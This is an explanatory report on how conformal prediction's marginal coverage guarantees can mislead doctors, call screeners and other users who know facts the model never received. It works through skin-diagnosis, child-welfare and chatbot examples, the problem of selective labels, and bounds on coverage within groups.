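# Why a model's coverage guarantee can mislead a user who knows more than the model

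## What a coverage guarantee promises

A coverage guarantee is a statement of how often a predictive model's answer will include the truth. For example, the guarantee might be that a model's list of possible diagnoses contains the right one for 90% of patients. Statisticians derive this figure from the information the model receives about each case. The model's users often know more about a case, and given what they know, the chance that the answer includes the truth can be very different from the stated figure.

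*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a doctor who sees patients remotely. A patient uploads a photo of a skin condition, a computer vision model analyses it, and the doctor looks at the photo and the model's output before advising the patient. Suppose the patient also mentions that the patch has doubled in size since the spring and that a parent had melanoma. The photo shows neither fact, so the model's output cannot reflect them.

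The doctor is the user, the person who sees the model's output and makes the decision. The photo makes up the model features, $X$, which are the information about a case that the model receives as input. The outcome, $Y$, is the true diagnosis. What the patient said is private information, $W$, which is any information about the case that the user has and the model does not, whether or not it is secret.

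### Calibrated probabilities

The most familiar way for a model to express uncertainty is a probability for each possible answer. Write $\hat p_y(X)$ for the probability that the model assigns to diagnosis $y$ when it receives the photo $X$. These probabilities are calibrated if, for every diagnosis $y$ and every value $b$ that the model reports,

$$\Pr\big(Y = y \mid \hat p_y(X) = b\big) = b.$$

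If a model is calibrated, then among all the patients to whom it assigns a 30% probability of psoriasis, 30% have psoriasis. Calibration describes the whole group of patients who receive the same probability, and patients within that group may differ in their risk. If 2% of all the patients who send photos have melanoma, a model that reports a 2% probability of melanoma for every photo is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify who has it.

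Image classifiers often fail even this test. They produce softmax values, which look like probabilities because they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, but Hullman and colleagues explain that the computation doesn't tie them to real frequencies. There are methods for correcting these values, but the stronger ones need much more data as the number of possible diagnoses grows. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed from the late 1990s onwards, has a more modest goal that it provably achieves.

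### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a prediction set, a list of possible answers, and lets the developer choose in advance how often the list may miss. The usual version, split conformal prediction, starts from a model that has finished training. It needs a further batch of $n$ cases with known answers that played no part in the training, called the calibration set. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the procedure for an error rate $\alpha$:

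1. Choose a score $s(x, y)$ that is large when answer $y$ fits features $x$ badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to $y$.
2. Compute the score of the true answer for each of the $n$ calibration cases.
3. Sort these scores and take the one in position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up, counting from the smallest. This is the threshold.
4. For a new case, put into the set every answer whose score does not exceed the threshold.

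Suppose a developer has nine past patients with confirmed diagnoses and accepts a 20% error rate. The nine scores, in ascending order, are 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31, 0.40, 0.62 and 0.85. (The last belongs to a patient whose true condition the model gave a probability of only 15%.) Since 0.8 × 10 = 8, the threshold is the 8th smallest score, 0.62, and the set for a new photo will contain every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. If the model assigns 0.50 to psoriasis, 0.40 to eczema, 0.07 to melanoma and 0.03 to everything else, the doctor sees a set containing psoriasis and eczema.

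Such sets contain the true diagnosis at least 80% of the time if the past cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. The proof adds a tenth score to the nine calibration scores, that of the new patient's true diagnosis, which is not yet known. Under exchangeability, the tenth score is equally likely to hold any rank among the ten. If it is one of the eight smallest, at most seven calibration scores lie below it, so it cannot exceed the 8th smallest calibration score, and the set contains the true diagnosis. This happens with probability 8/10. Ties between scores can only raise that probability.

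In general form, the result is

$$\Pr\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $C(X_{n+1})$ is the prediction set for the new case. Statisticians call this marginal coverage: the share of all cases, taken together, in which the set contains the true answer. Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that without ties the coverage exceeds the target by at most $1/(n+1)$, so the method does not buy its guarantee with needless caution.

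The argument doesn't depend on the model's quality, so a bad model gets the same guarantee as a good one, but with larger sets. In extreme cases, the guarantee is uninformative. With nine calibration cases and an error rate of 5%, for example, step 3 requires the tenth smallest of nine scores. No such score exists, so the threshold is infinite and the set includes every possible diagnosis.

Exchangeability, however, matters a great deal. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models of chronic kidney disease with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage was as high as 97% on data like those used for calibration, but fell to between 22% and 25% on patients from MIMIC, a separate database of hospital records. The paper recommends using coverage as an alarm for such changes in patients. It is a good alarm, but a hospital can measure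 coverage only after it has the true diagnoses.

### What the promise averages over

The probability in the coverage formula is taken over the draw of both the calibration cases and the new case. The 80% in the example is the coverage a developer would find over many repetitions, each with nine new calibration patients and a new patient to diagnose.

A hospital calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for months, so its coverage depends on which calibration set it happened to draw. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent cases with no tied scores, coverage on future cases varies between calibration sets according to a Beta distribution. With nine calibration scores and a target error rate of 20%, the distribution is Beta(8, 2), which has a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. Roughly one calibration set in five would give the hospital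 coverage below 70%.

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, found the same spread in real data. They trained a classifier to distinguish nine types of tissue in images of the colon, calibrated it repeatedly on small sets with a target of 90% coverage, and measured the coverage each set produced. With ten calibration images, 19% of the sets gave coverage below 85%, almost exactly what the theory predicts. With 200 images, the shortfall disappeared. More data fixes this part of the problem because the spread shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of calibration cases.

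The guarantee is an average over new cases, and more calibration data will not change that. In the worked example, a photo produces an empty set when no diagnosis reaches a probability of 0.38. An empty set cannot contain the true diagnosis, so a doctor who took 80% as the chance that this patient's set contains it would be mistaken. The guarantee still holds because other patients' sets contain the true diagnosis often enough to bring the average up to 80%.

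Less obvious cases are more harmful. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) applies conformal prediction to skin images with seven diagnoses. Overall coverage was on target, but it was above target for ordinary moles, the common and harmless class, and below target for every other diagnosis, including melanoma. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, 95% of patients are white and 5% are Black, so coverage of 92% for white patients and 62% for Black patients still satisfies a 90% guarantee.

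A doctor would like conditional coverage, which is the same share counted only among cases with a stated property, ideally among cases with exactly this photo. Mathematicians have shown that no method can deliver that ideal from finite data without assumptions about the distribution. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) restates this result and starts from it to measure the shortfall. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) explains that when the features vary continuously and the outcome is a number, a method that met the standard for every distribution would have to return sets of infinite size. Coverage within groups that the developer names beforehand is possible but requires more data.

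### Misreadings in medical papers

Hullman and colleagues point out that applied papers sometimes describe the output of split conformal prediction as "personalized" or "individualized" uncertainty. They compare this mistake to an old misreading of confidence intervals, in which readers take 95% to be the probability that a particular interval contains the true value. Jessica Hullman's blog post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* lists the mistake about conformal prediction first among four misconceptions found in the medical literature.

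Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee is an average over a population, so it does not answer an individual patient who asks "Are you sure?" The post's example is a 2023 commentary in *Nature Medicine* by Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues. *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient* rightly objects that a tool that is accurate on average cannot give every patient a reliable answer to that question. It then offers conformal prediction as the remedy, on the grounds that it turns a rough, population-level notion of uncertainty into "a rigorous assessment of uncertainty for each individual".

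The set depends on the individual patient's data, and with a sensible score it tends to be longer when the photo is hard to classify, which is useful to know. But Hullman remarks, in reply to a reader of the post, that people seem to wrongly infer from this use of individual data that the coverage probability holds for the individual.

Papers before and after the commentary also moved from the marginal guarantee to claims about individual cases. In *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, Vazquez and Facelli (2022) reviewed 14 clinical papers and concluded that the method gives important insight into the accuracy of individual predictions. In April 2025, Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* that the statistical frameworks for rigorous personal assessments were "currently incomplete". This was much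 more cautious than what some of them had written two years earlier. Yet that December, in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025) stated the marginal guarantee correctly, then wrote in the next sentence that the method "provides a confidence bound for each patient".

Some users also read a set with a single answer as a sign of certainty. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification*, sort heart patients into four groups by predicted risk and by the size of the prediction set, and count a one-label set as high certainty. This did little harm in their test data. Under their preferred rule for combining repeated runs, the single label was right for 95% of the patients who got one, or 39 out of 41. But that figure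 was measured on a small sample, and the 90% guarantee does not imply it. Mehrtens and colleagues found several publications that kept only the one-label sets to raise accuracy, and they object that the method gives no control over accuracy within that group. On the new hospital's patients, two of the kidney models gave almost everyone a single label, and the label was wrong for about three quarters of them.

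Other misreadings concern exchangeability. *Enhancing Patient Selection in Sepsis Clinical Trials Design* describes conformal prediction as mathematically guaranteed to be reliable for samples "that differ from the training data". This is correct if it means patients who were not in the training data, but false if it means patients of a different kind. Hullman's post reports that some papers, similarly loosely, present the score as a detector of unfamiliar patients. The score measures how badly a particular diagnosis fits a particular photo, by the model's estimate, and it offers no protection when the population changes.

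Some versions of conformal prediction offer guarantees for each diagnosis or for chosen groups. The last misconception in the post is the sceptics' belief that the method can never offer more than the overall average. Mehrtens and colleagues acknowledge these versions but dispute that they are practical, because each class and each combination of attributes needs its own calibration cases, and rare diseases do not provide them.

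### When the user knows more than the model

Even if a doctor avoided all these mistakes and a method could achieve 90% coverage for each possible photo, which is impossible, that figure would still be an average over all patients whose photos look like this one. It would combine patients who have a fast-growing patch and a family history of melanoma with patients who have neither. A calibrated probability has the same limitation. At best the model supplies $\Pr(Y \mid X)$, the probability of a diagnosis given the photo, while the doctor needs $\Pr(Y \mid X, W)$, where $W$ is what the doctor learned from talking to the patient. The two are the same for every patient only if the conversation adds no information about the diagnosis beyond what is in the photo.

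This report examines a general conclusion that Hullman and colleagues draw from this. They argue that whenever there is reason to believe the user has information the model doesn't encode, one should expect probabilities based only on the model's information to be wrong from the user's point of view.

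## How users come to know things the model does not

Hullman and colleagues' conclusion is about users who have information the model doesn't encode. A doctor may also disagree with a model because the doctor reads the photo better, the patients have changed since calibration, or the model's probabilities are wrong. These problems need different fixes, so a definition of private information has to distinguish between them.

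### What counts as private information

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, assume that an outcome depends on the model features, on further information that only a human expert has, and on chance. With $W$ for the expert's information, this is

$$Y = f(X, W) + \varepsilon,$$

where $f$ is an unknown function and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with an average of zero. The expert adds something only if $W$ carries information about the outcome beyond what is in $X$, and if the expert can pick up on it. A doctor may know the name of a patient's dog, which the photo doesn't show, but the name doesn't change the probability of any diagnosis.

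Machine learning researchers also use the term "unobservables", which *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) defines as features that influence the outcome but are unavailable to the model. Useful private information is the subset of unobservables that the user can observe. A gene that nobody has tested for is an unobservable, but it gives the doctor no information that the model lacks.

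Someone with private information can still predict worse than a model without it. In a simplified version of an example by Alur and colleagues, $Y = X + W$, where $X$ is 3 or −3 and $W$ is 1 or −1, all equally likely and independent. A model that receives $X$ predicts $X$ and misses by 1 every time. An expert who sees both numbers but adds up only their signs predicts 2, 0 or −2 and misses by 2 every time. Yet anyone with both $X$ and the expert's prediction could work out $W$ and predict $Y$ exactly. Comparing error rates would miss the expert's contribution, so Alur and colleagues propose a statistical test for it.

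### Skill, changing populations and poor calibration

Suppose the doctor notices an irregular border that the classifier misses. The border is in the photo the model received, so the doctor has greater skill but no private information. Research on complementarity, in which user and model together do better than either alone, makes the same distinction. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, describe an "input-processing-output" model of decisions that separates information asymmetry (the two receive different inputs) from capability asymmetry (they can do different things with them). *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) likewise lists different inputs as a source of complementarity. Ferrario and colleagues object that the input-processing-output model is very general and leaves out how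 a user and a system compare and reconcile their answers. The distinction is still useful because a better model trained on the same photos could match the doctor's skill, but no model could recover from a photo what the doctor learned in a conversation.

Image classifiers usually work on a shrunken copy of a photo. If the irregular border is visible only at full size, the doctor does have private information, because the detail never reached the model. Even without private information, a doctor who is better at reading the photo than a calibrated model has good reason to depart from its 30%, because the doctor can tell apart some of the patients to whom the model assigns that figure.

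A change in the population breaks the coverage guarantee, as it did for the kidney models whose coverage collapsed on another database's patients, but an information gap can exist while the guarantee holds. The two are hard to tell apart when the user knows a fact about many patients at once. Suppose a doctor hears on Monday that measles has broken out in town, and on Tuesday a parent sends a photo of a child's rash. If the calibration cases come from many towns and years and include outbreaks about as often as future cases will, the news is private information. Average coverage is still on target, but this child's risk is higher than the photo suggests. If the calibration cases include no outbreaks and the hospital now faces a long one, the population has changed and average coverage is off target too. The doctor knows the same thing in both situations, but the developer averages over a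 different collection of cases.

A developer can detect poor calibration from the model's own records. If 45% of the patients with a stated 30% probability of psoriasis turn out to have it, the developer can correct the number without learning anything new about them. Staff at the child-abuse hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a computed risk score, and a supervisor told Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, that families with many past reports tend to get high scores. Past reports are among the model's inputs, so if these families' scores are too high on average, the county's records could reveal this calibration fault within the group. But some call screeners had also concluded from their phone conversations that particular families had a long history only because the parents kept reporting each other during a dispute.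 That is private information, and it would still matter after a developer had corrected the scores.

### Observations that nobody records

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours at the hotline. They watched nine call screeners and two supervisors at work, and interviewed all eleven along with two more supervisors. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county introduced in 2016, uses hundreds of items in administrative records to score, from 1 to 20, the risk that the authorities will later remove a child from home. The screener also hears the caller's story.

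In one case, the tool's inputs wrongly included a child's father. The screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and the staff overrode the high score. In another, the score was low, but the caller described a worrying relative who was visiting the child, and the staff sent the case for investigation. The tool had no record of the visit. Since 2018 its inputs have included a category for each allegation, such as neglect or parent-child conflict, but not the details the screeners relied on.

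These are the workers' own accounts, and the interviews can't establish that the decisions were right. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same hotline, offers some support. It found that workers could detect and override erroneous scores, and suggested that they did so by checking scores against facts the tool lacked. Kawakami and colleagues watched workers make these checks.

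Teachers also learn much that no software records. Holstein and Aleven (2021), in *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education*, developed smart glasses called Lumilo for classes that use mathematics tutoring software. The glasses show the teacher a symbol above the head of any pupil who seems stuck or off task. During a pilot, one alert marked a seventh-grader as possibly off task, and it was correct. The teacher knew that this was out of character, asked how the pupil was feeling, and learned that the cause was a break-up the weekend before, which the software could not have found out.

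Holstein and Aleven then ran a classroom experiment with 343 pupils, 18 classes and 8 teachers. Some classes had the full glasses, some had glasses without the analysis, and some had none. They concluded that pupils learn more when teachers and AI tutors work together. The design separates the effect of the analysis from the novelty of the glasses, but it doesn't measure how much of the benefit came from what only the teachers knew.

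In a more recent trial in UK classrooms, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors supervised the messages of LearnLM, a Google model designed for teaching. Of the pupils who received this help, 66.2% correctly answered the first question of the next unit, compared with 60.7% of those with a human tutor alone. The supervising tutors still had to add social and emotional nuance from their own understanding of the pupils.

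In hospitals, a nurse's worry can reflect something the model does not know. In *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (Blythe, Naicker and colleagues, 2024), doctors in Brisbane said they gave more weight to a nurse's concern about a patient than to the computed warning score. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 articles on nurse worry, which many warning systems accept as grounds for calling help when other clinical signs don't indicate deterioration. The review also notes that the meaning of "worry" isn't always clear, so recording only that a nurse is worried leaves out part of what the nurse has noticed.

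### Inputs that developers leave out

Other information is on file, but the model doesn't receive it. The Brisbane warning score converts a patient's vital signs at a single moment into a number. It leaves out the patient's conditions, medicines and earlier readings, all of which clinicians use to interpret the current readings. Low blood oxygen is alarming in most people but may be normal for someone with chronic lung disease. A nurse who knows the patient's history has private information relative to the score, even though the hospital's computers also hold that history.

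Privacy and agreements between institutions can have the same effect. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studies a child-protection tool in a large Colorado county. To protect privacy, the developers ran the tool on state servers, which never receive the text of incoming reports, so the current allegation is not an input. The model also excludes race, ethnicity and disability, and the developers agreed the choice of inputs with their local partners. Colorado could also supply fewer variables than Allegheny County. The score therefore depends mainly on a family's past dealings with the agency, although 29% of the children in the study had none. A child with a long history would probably score high even if the new allegation, when read aloud, did not amount to abuse or neglect under state law.

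Because of exclusions like these, it may not always be right for a user to apply information the model lacks. Staff may know a child's race, and race may be statistically informative, but a developer who removed it did so to keep it from influencing the decision. The mathematics of private information doesn't determine which facts a decision-maker is allowed to use.

The Colorado study is also the strongest field test of what such a division of information can achieve. Grimon and Mills randomised 4,681 children by household, so that the teams deciding whether to investigate could see the score for only some families. Access to the score reduced hospital admissions for injuries by 21% without changing the overall rate of investigation. A combined index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The teams' notes suggest that they paid more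 attention to changes in a family's circumstances when the score summarised its history for them. The study also found that teams with the score would outperform the algorithm alone, but this finding rests on simulations because, for legal and practical reasons, the algorithm could not be left to decide alone for any group of families.

### Facts newer than the record

Even a model connected to the full medical record receives some facts late. Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, explain that doctors and nurses often write their notes well after examining a patient, and copy old text into new notes. Bedside charts lag too, especially on busy shifts. Yet a nurse may already have noticed that a patient has become agitated, struggles to speak or isn't responding to treatment. Someone may update the record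 within hours, but the patient may need help before then.

### What people don't tell a chatbot

A chatbot user types in the features the model receives, and whatever the user leaves out is private information. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much can go wrong by giving 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios, ten in all, and asking which conditions might explain the symptoms and what level of care to seek. They randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source.

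When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models identified, on average, a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group did. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers examined, the participant's first message contained only part of the relevant information.

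Missing information explains only some of this drop. Models often named a relevant condition that the participant then left out of the final answer, so the study also measured how people use advice. The models date from 2024, and the participants were describing a written scenario, not their own symptoms. Still, the study clearly shows that a model's accuracy on complete descriptions doesn't carry over to the descriptions people type.

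Real conversations contain the same omissions. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of health questions in large collections of chatbot conversations, observes that patients rarely give all the necessary details at first, partly because they don't know which ones matter. In one pattern, a user asks how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentions that a clinician called it genetic and said nothing could be done.

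A doctor who knows that a skin patch has doubled in size also knows that this is a bad sign, and can adjust for it. A patient may have noticed the growth without recognising its significance. The patient then knows something the model does not, but can't use it to correct the model's answer and has no reason to doubt that answer.

### When the calibration data carry the gap

Developers often can't measure even $\Pr(Y \mid X)$ correctly from past cases, because outcomes are known only for cases in which someone chose to act. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes this problem of "selective labels" in settings from bail to medical diagnosis. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a defendant whom a judge keeps in jail can't miss a court date, so the records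 can't show whether the defendant would have missed one if released. In the skin example, confirmed diagnoses may come mainly from patients whose doctors ordered a biopsy, perhaps because of something the patient said.

The Allegheny child protection hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), and cannot investigate them all. Suppose that 1,000 families have identical records, and so identical model features, but that half of the callers tell an alarming story and half a reassuring one. Suppose also that an investigation always reveals whether a child is being harmed, and that screeners investigate most of the alarming cases and few of the others.

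| Caller's story | Families | Families with harm | Families investigated | Harm found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 500 | 200 (40%) | 400 | 160 |
| Reassuring | 500 | 50 (10%) | 100 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 500 | 170 (34%) |

A model trained and calibrated on the investigated families will report a 34% risk for every family with these records. The true average is 25%, and the risk is either 40% or 10% given what the screener heard on the call. The developer would not see the error, because checking the model against other investigated families would confirm the 34%. Conformal prediction has the same weakness, because its guarantee would apply to future families whom screeners choose to investigate in the same way, but not to the full set of families people call about.

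Statisticians can sometimes correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case it has too few of. That doesn't help here, because nothing in the model's data distinguishes the investigated families from the uninvestigated ones. As Holstein and colleagues point out, such corrections assume that the people who chose which families to investigate had no relevant information beyond what is in the model's data. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that the corrections often fail even when this assumption holds. For example, if screeners always dismiss a certain kind of call, there are no outcomes for that kind to weight more heavily. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in part of what is missing by using cases on which experts consistently agree, which helps to the extent that the experts are right.

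The problem gets worse when the model's own scores determine which outcomes are observed. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) considers lenders, schools and others who learn an applicant's outcome only if the model's score is above a threshold. In one of its examples, every accepted applicant has a good outcome, so the data for the next model contain no failures.

The best remedy is to use an outcome that someone records whether or not anyone acts. Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records partly for this reason, since a child can appear in them without any investigation. Such outcomes are still imperfect substitutes. Most injuries are unrelated to maltreatment, and much maltreatment never leads to a hospital visit.

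### Have richer inputs closed the gap?

Models can now read clinical notes, images and conversations, so they receive information that earlier systems could not. Arvelo and colleagues studied the short pager messages that hospital staff send each other about patients. They used 1.5 million messages from 111,346 hospital stays to predict emergencies such as cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care. They measured the probability that a model ranks a patient who will deteriorate above one who won't, which is 0.5 for guessing. Over a 12-hour horizon, the hospital's existing score achieved 0.773, the messages alone 0.724, and the two together 0.797.

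The improvement is modest, and the uncertainty ranges of the existing and combined scores overlap. The combined score was available only when a new message arrived, and 54% of emergencies had no new message in the six hours before them. The messages date from 2018 to 2021, and the researchers used an older type of neural network to read them. Today's language models might extract more from the same text, but they would still lack any observations the nurses didn't send.

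Another approach is for the system to ask users for context before answering. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), by a Google Research team, reports four studies in which a total of 163 people discussed their own health questions with chatbots. The team built a chatbot that does this, and in a blinded, randomised comparison participants rated it more helpful, relevant and tailored than a standard one. These ratings of their experience don't show that the advice was more accurate.

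*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) comes closer to measuring accuracy. Its software uses structured medical knowledge to identify facts missing from a question, then asks the patient for them. When patients had withheld relevant context, obtaining it helped far more than rewording the question, and the gains were concentrated in cases where the withheld fact was decisive. The software also did best with four of five language models in a diet task where the comparison prompts already included the patient's context, so not all of its benefit came from obtaining missing facts.

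These results support the view that the gap has narrowed where people write things down or answer questions, but they give no reason to expect it to disappear. Software can collect only the information that its designers or its training led it to treat as relevant, and a user can keep learning after the model has produced its output. For example, the teacher learned about the break-up only because the Lumilo alert prompted a conversation. Better models may prompt more such conversations, which would give users more private information.

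### Users who don't know what the model received

To use private information well, a person has to know that the model lacks it. Kawakami and colleagues found that most of the Allegheny staff knew very little about how their tool worked or what data it used, even after years of daily use. One screener asked the interviewer to explain it. The county publishes documentation online but told its workers little because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. The screen shows a number or an instruction to investigate, but not what went into it.

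The staff therefore bet informally on what a score would be, and some ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how the number changed. They often guessed well, but the scores still surprised them. Holstein and colleagues describe the same uncertainty in earlier field research and tested on-screen prompts about unseen features as a remedy.

A screener who doesn't know which inputs the model uses can give information too much or too little weight. The screener may count a family's past reports twice, not realising that the score already reflects them, or underweight the phone call, wrongly assuming that the score takes account of it.

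In the Colorado trial, by contrast, workers knew what the tool predicted and what kinds of data it used. Grimon and Mills think this is one reason the teams could combine the score with their own knowledge. The workers' knowledge of the tool was still limited, because the developers had agreed with the county not to disclose which of the publicly listed candidate inputs the final model used.

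## Coverage once the user's information is counted

Suppose 1,000 patients send the remote doctor photos from which the model extracts identical features. Of these patients, 80 have melanoma and 920 have a harmless condition. The model gives melanoma a probability of 8%, which exactly matches the rate in this group. Its prediction set includes every answer with a probability of at least 10%, so the set for all 1,000 patients contains only "harmless".

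The doctor asks each patient whether the lesion has changed recently. Of the 80 patients with melanoma, 32 say yes, as do 92 of the 920 others. The model never receives the answers, so they are private information.

| Recent change | Patients | Melanoma | Harmless | Risk of melanoma | Coverage of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 124 | 32 | 92 | 25.8% | 74.2% |
| No | 876 | 48 | 828 | 5.5% | 94.5% |
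| All | 1,000 | 80 | 920 | 8.0% | 92.0% |

The set contains the true answer for 92% of the patients, so a developer who promised 90% has kept the promise. But the set is wrong more than a quarter of the time for patients whose lesion has changed, and less than 8% of the time for the rest.

Coverage has to move in both directions, because the overall figure is a weighted average of the other two:

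$$0.92 = 0.124 \times 0.742 + 0.876 \times 0.945.$$

If one group is below 92%, the other must be above it. So the doctor can't treat the guarantee as a safe minimum or correct it by trusting every set a little less. The right correction depends on what the patient said, and even "no, it looks the same as ever" is information the model doesn't have.

Even a guarantee conditional on the features would not help, because all 1,000 patients have the same features and 92% is already the coverage for this exact photo, $\Pr(Y \in C(X) \mid X)$. The doctor needs $\Pr(Y \in C(X) \mid X, W)$, and the gap between 92% and 74.2% comes entirely from one question. Hullman and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the private information fully reveals the outcome and the features reveal nothing. If the doctor has already read a conclusive biopsy report, the coverage for that patient is either 100%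 or 0%.

### How low coverage can go

There is a limit to how much a private fact can lower coverage, and it depends on how common the fact is. Suppose a prediction set misses the true answer in at most a share $\alpha$ of all cases. The misses among patients with the fact $W$ are only some of these misses, so

$$\alpha \;\ge\; \Pr(\text{miss}) \;\ge\; \Pr(\text{miss and } W) \;=\; \Pr(W)\,\Pr(\text{miss} \mid W).$$

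Dividing by $\Pr(W)$ gives a bound on coverage among the patients with the fact:

$$\Pr(\text{covered} \mid W) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\alpha}{\Pr(W)}.$$

For a 90% guarantee, the bound takes these values:

| Share of cases with the private fact | Lowest possible coverage among them |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 30% | 67% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 12.4% | 19% |
| 10% or less | 0% |

In the last row, the guarantee gives no protection. If a tenth of patients have the fact, the set could be wrong for every one of them and still be right for 90% of patients overall. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a 95% guarantee for predictions of how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for older patients. By the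 bound, this can happen only if patients under 25 make up 5% of the total or less.

These are worst cases. In the melanoma example, the set misses 8% of patients and 12.4% have a changed lesion, so coverage among those with a changed lesion could have been as low as 35.5%. The actual coverage is 74.2% because 48 of the 80 melanomas occur in patients who report no change. The bound depends on the size of the group but not on how strongly a changed lesion points to melanoma.

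But the doctor usually knows more than one fact about the patient. A changed lesion may be fairly common, but few patients have a changed lesion that bleeds and a parent who had melanoma. The more the doctor learns, the fewer patients fit the whole description, and the less the guarantee implies about them. Patients who share both this history and this photo are such a small share of all cases that the lower bound on their coverage is zero.

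In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the same limit in a different form: coverage in a group with population share $\pi$ can fall short of the target by at most $\alpha(1-\pi)/\pi$. They also measured actual shortfalls in Alzheimer's disease prediction, using models that take a patient's brain measurements and cognitive scores from one visit and forecast them up to four years ahead. For each of eight attributes, such as age or genetic risk, they chose the highest-risk group before looking at any coverage figures.

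With one threshold for all patients, coverage averaged 6.1 percentage points below the target in groups defined by clinical or genetic risk. Groups defined by sex, age, education or race showed no average shortfall, although some were below the target and others above. Among patients with the most severe dementia ratings in one cohort, coverage was 82.5% against a target of 90%. That figure comes from only 40 visits, but the pattern is worrying because the patients with the lowest coverage were often the sickest.

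### Protecting every group with higher overall coverage

A developer who doesn't know what users will know can still use the bound to choose an overall error rate. Lowering that rate to $\alpha\delta$ guarantees coverage of $1-\alpha$ in every group with a share of at least $\delta$, because the bound limits the error rate in such a group to $\alpha\delta/\delta = \alpha$. Barber and colleagues prove this for groups defined by the model's features. The proof depends only on the group's share, so it also holds for groups that only the user can identify.

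Guaranteeing coverage within groups requires wider intervals. To guarantee 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients, the developer needs 99.5% coverage overall. If the errors of a blood pressure forecast follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side and a 99.5% interval extends 2.81, so every patient's interval becomes 43% wider. Extending the guarantee to groups as small as 1% of patients requires 99.95% coverage overall and intervals 78% wider than the original 95% intervals.

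Guaranteeing coverage in every group can make lists of diagnoses useless. Patients with a changed lesion make up 12.4% of the 1,000, so to guarantee 90% coverage in every group of that size, the developer must lower the overall error rate to 1.24%. The list "harmless" has an error rate of 8%, and the only way to lower it is to add "melanoma". A list with both answers is never wrong, but the doctor learns nothing from it. Even if the software added "melanoma" only for randomly chosen patients, it would have to do so for about 845 of the 1,000 to reach 1.24%.

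If the user's private fact could be anything, a method can keep the error rate at or below $\alpha$ in every group of share $\delta$ only if its sets miss at most $\alpha\delta$ of all cases. If they miss more, some group of share $\delta$ contains enough of the misses to have an error rate above $\alpha$, and a user might know exactly the fact that picks out this group. In practice users don't know facts that pick out the misses this well, so the guarantee mostly protects against situations that won't occur. But the developer can't tell which situations will occur, because they have no data on what users know.

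### Why a cleverer method can do little better

Protecting only the groups that the model's own features define might be more promising. A method could then find the kinds of photo on which it does badly and lengthen the sets only for those. If the groups were narrowed to single photos, the method would have to achieve the stated coverage for each one, which no useful "distribution-free" method can do. A distribution-free method is one whose guarantee holds whatever the true relationship between features and outcomes.

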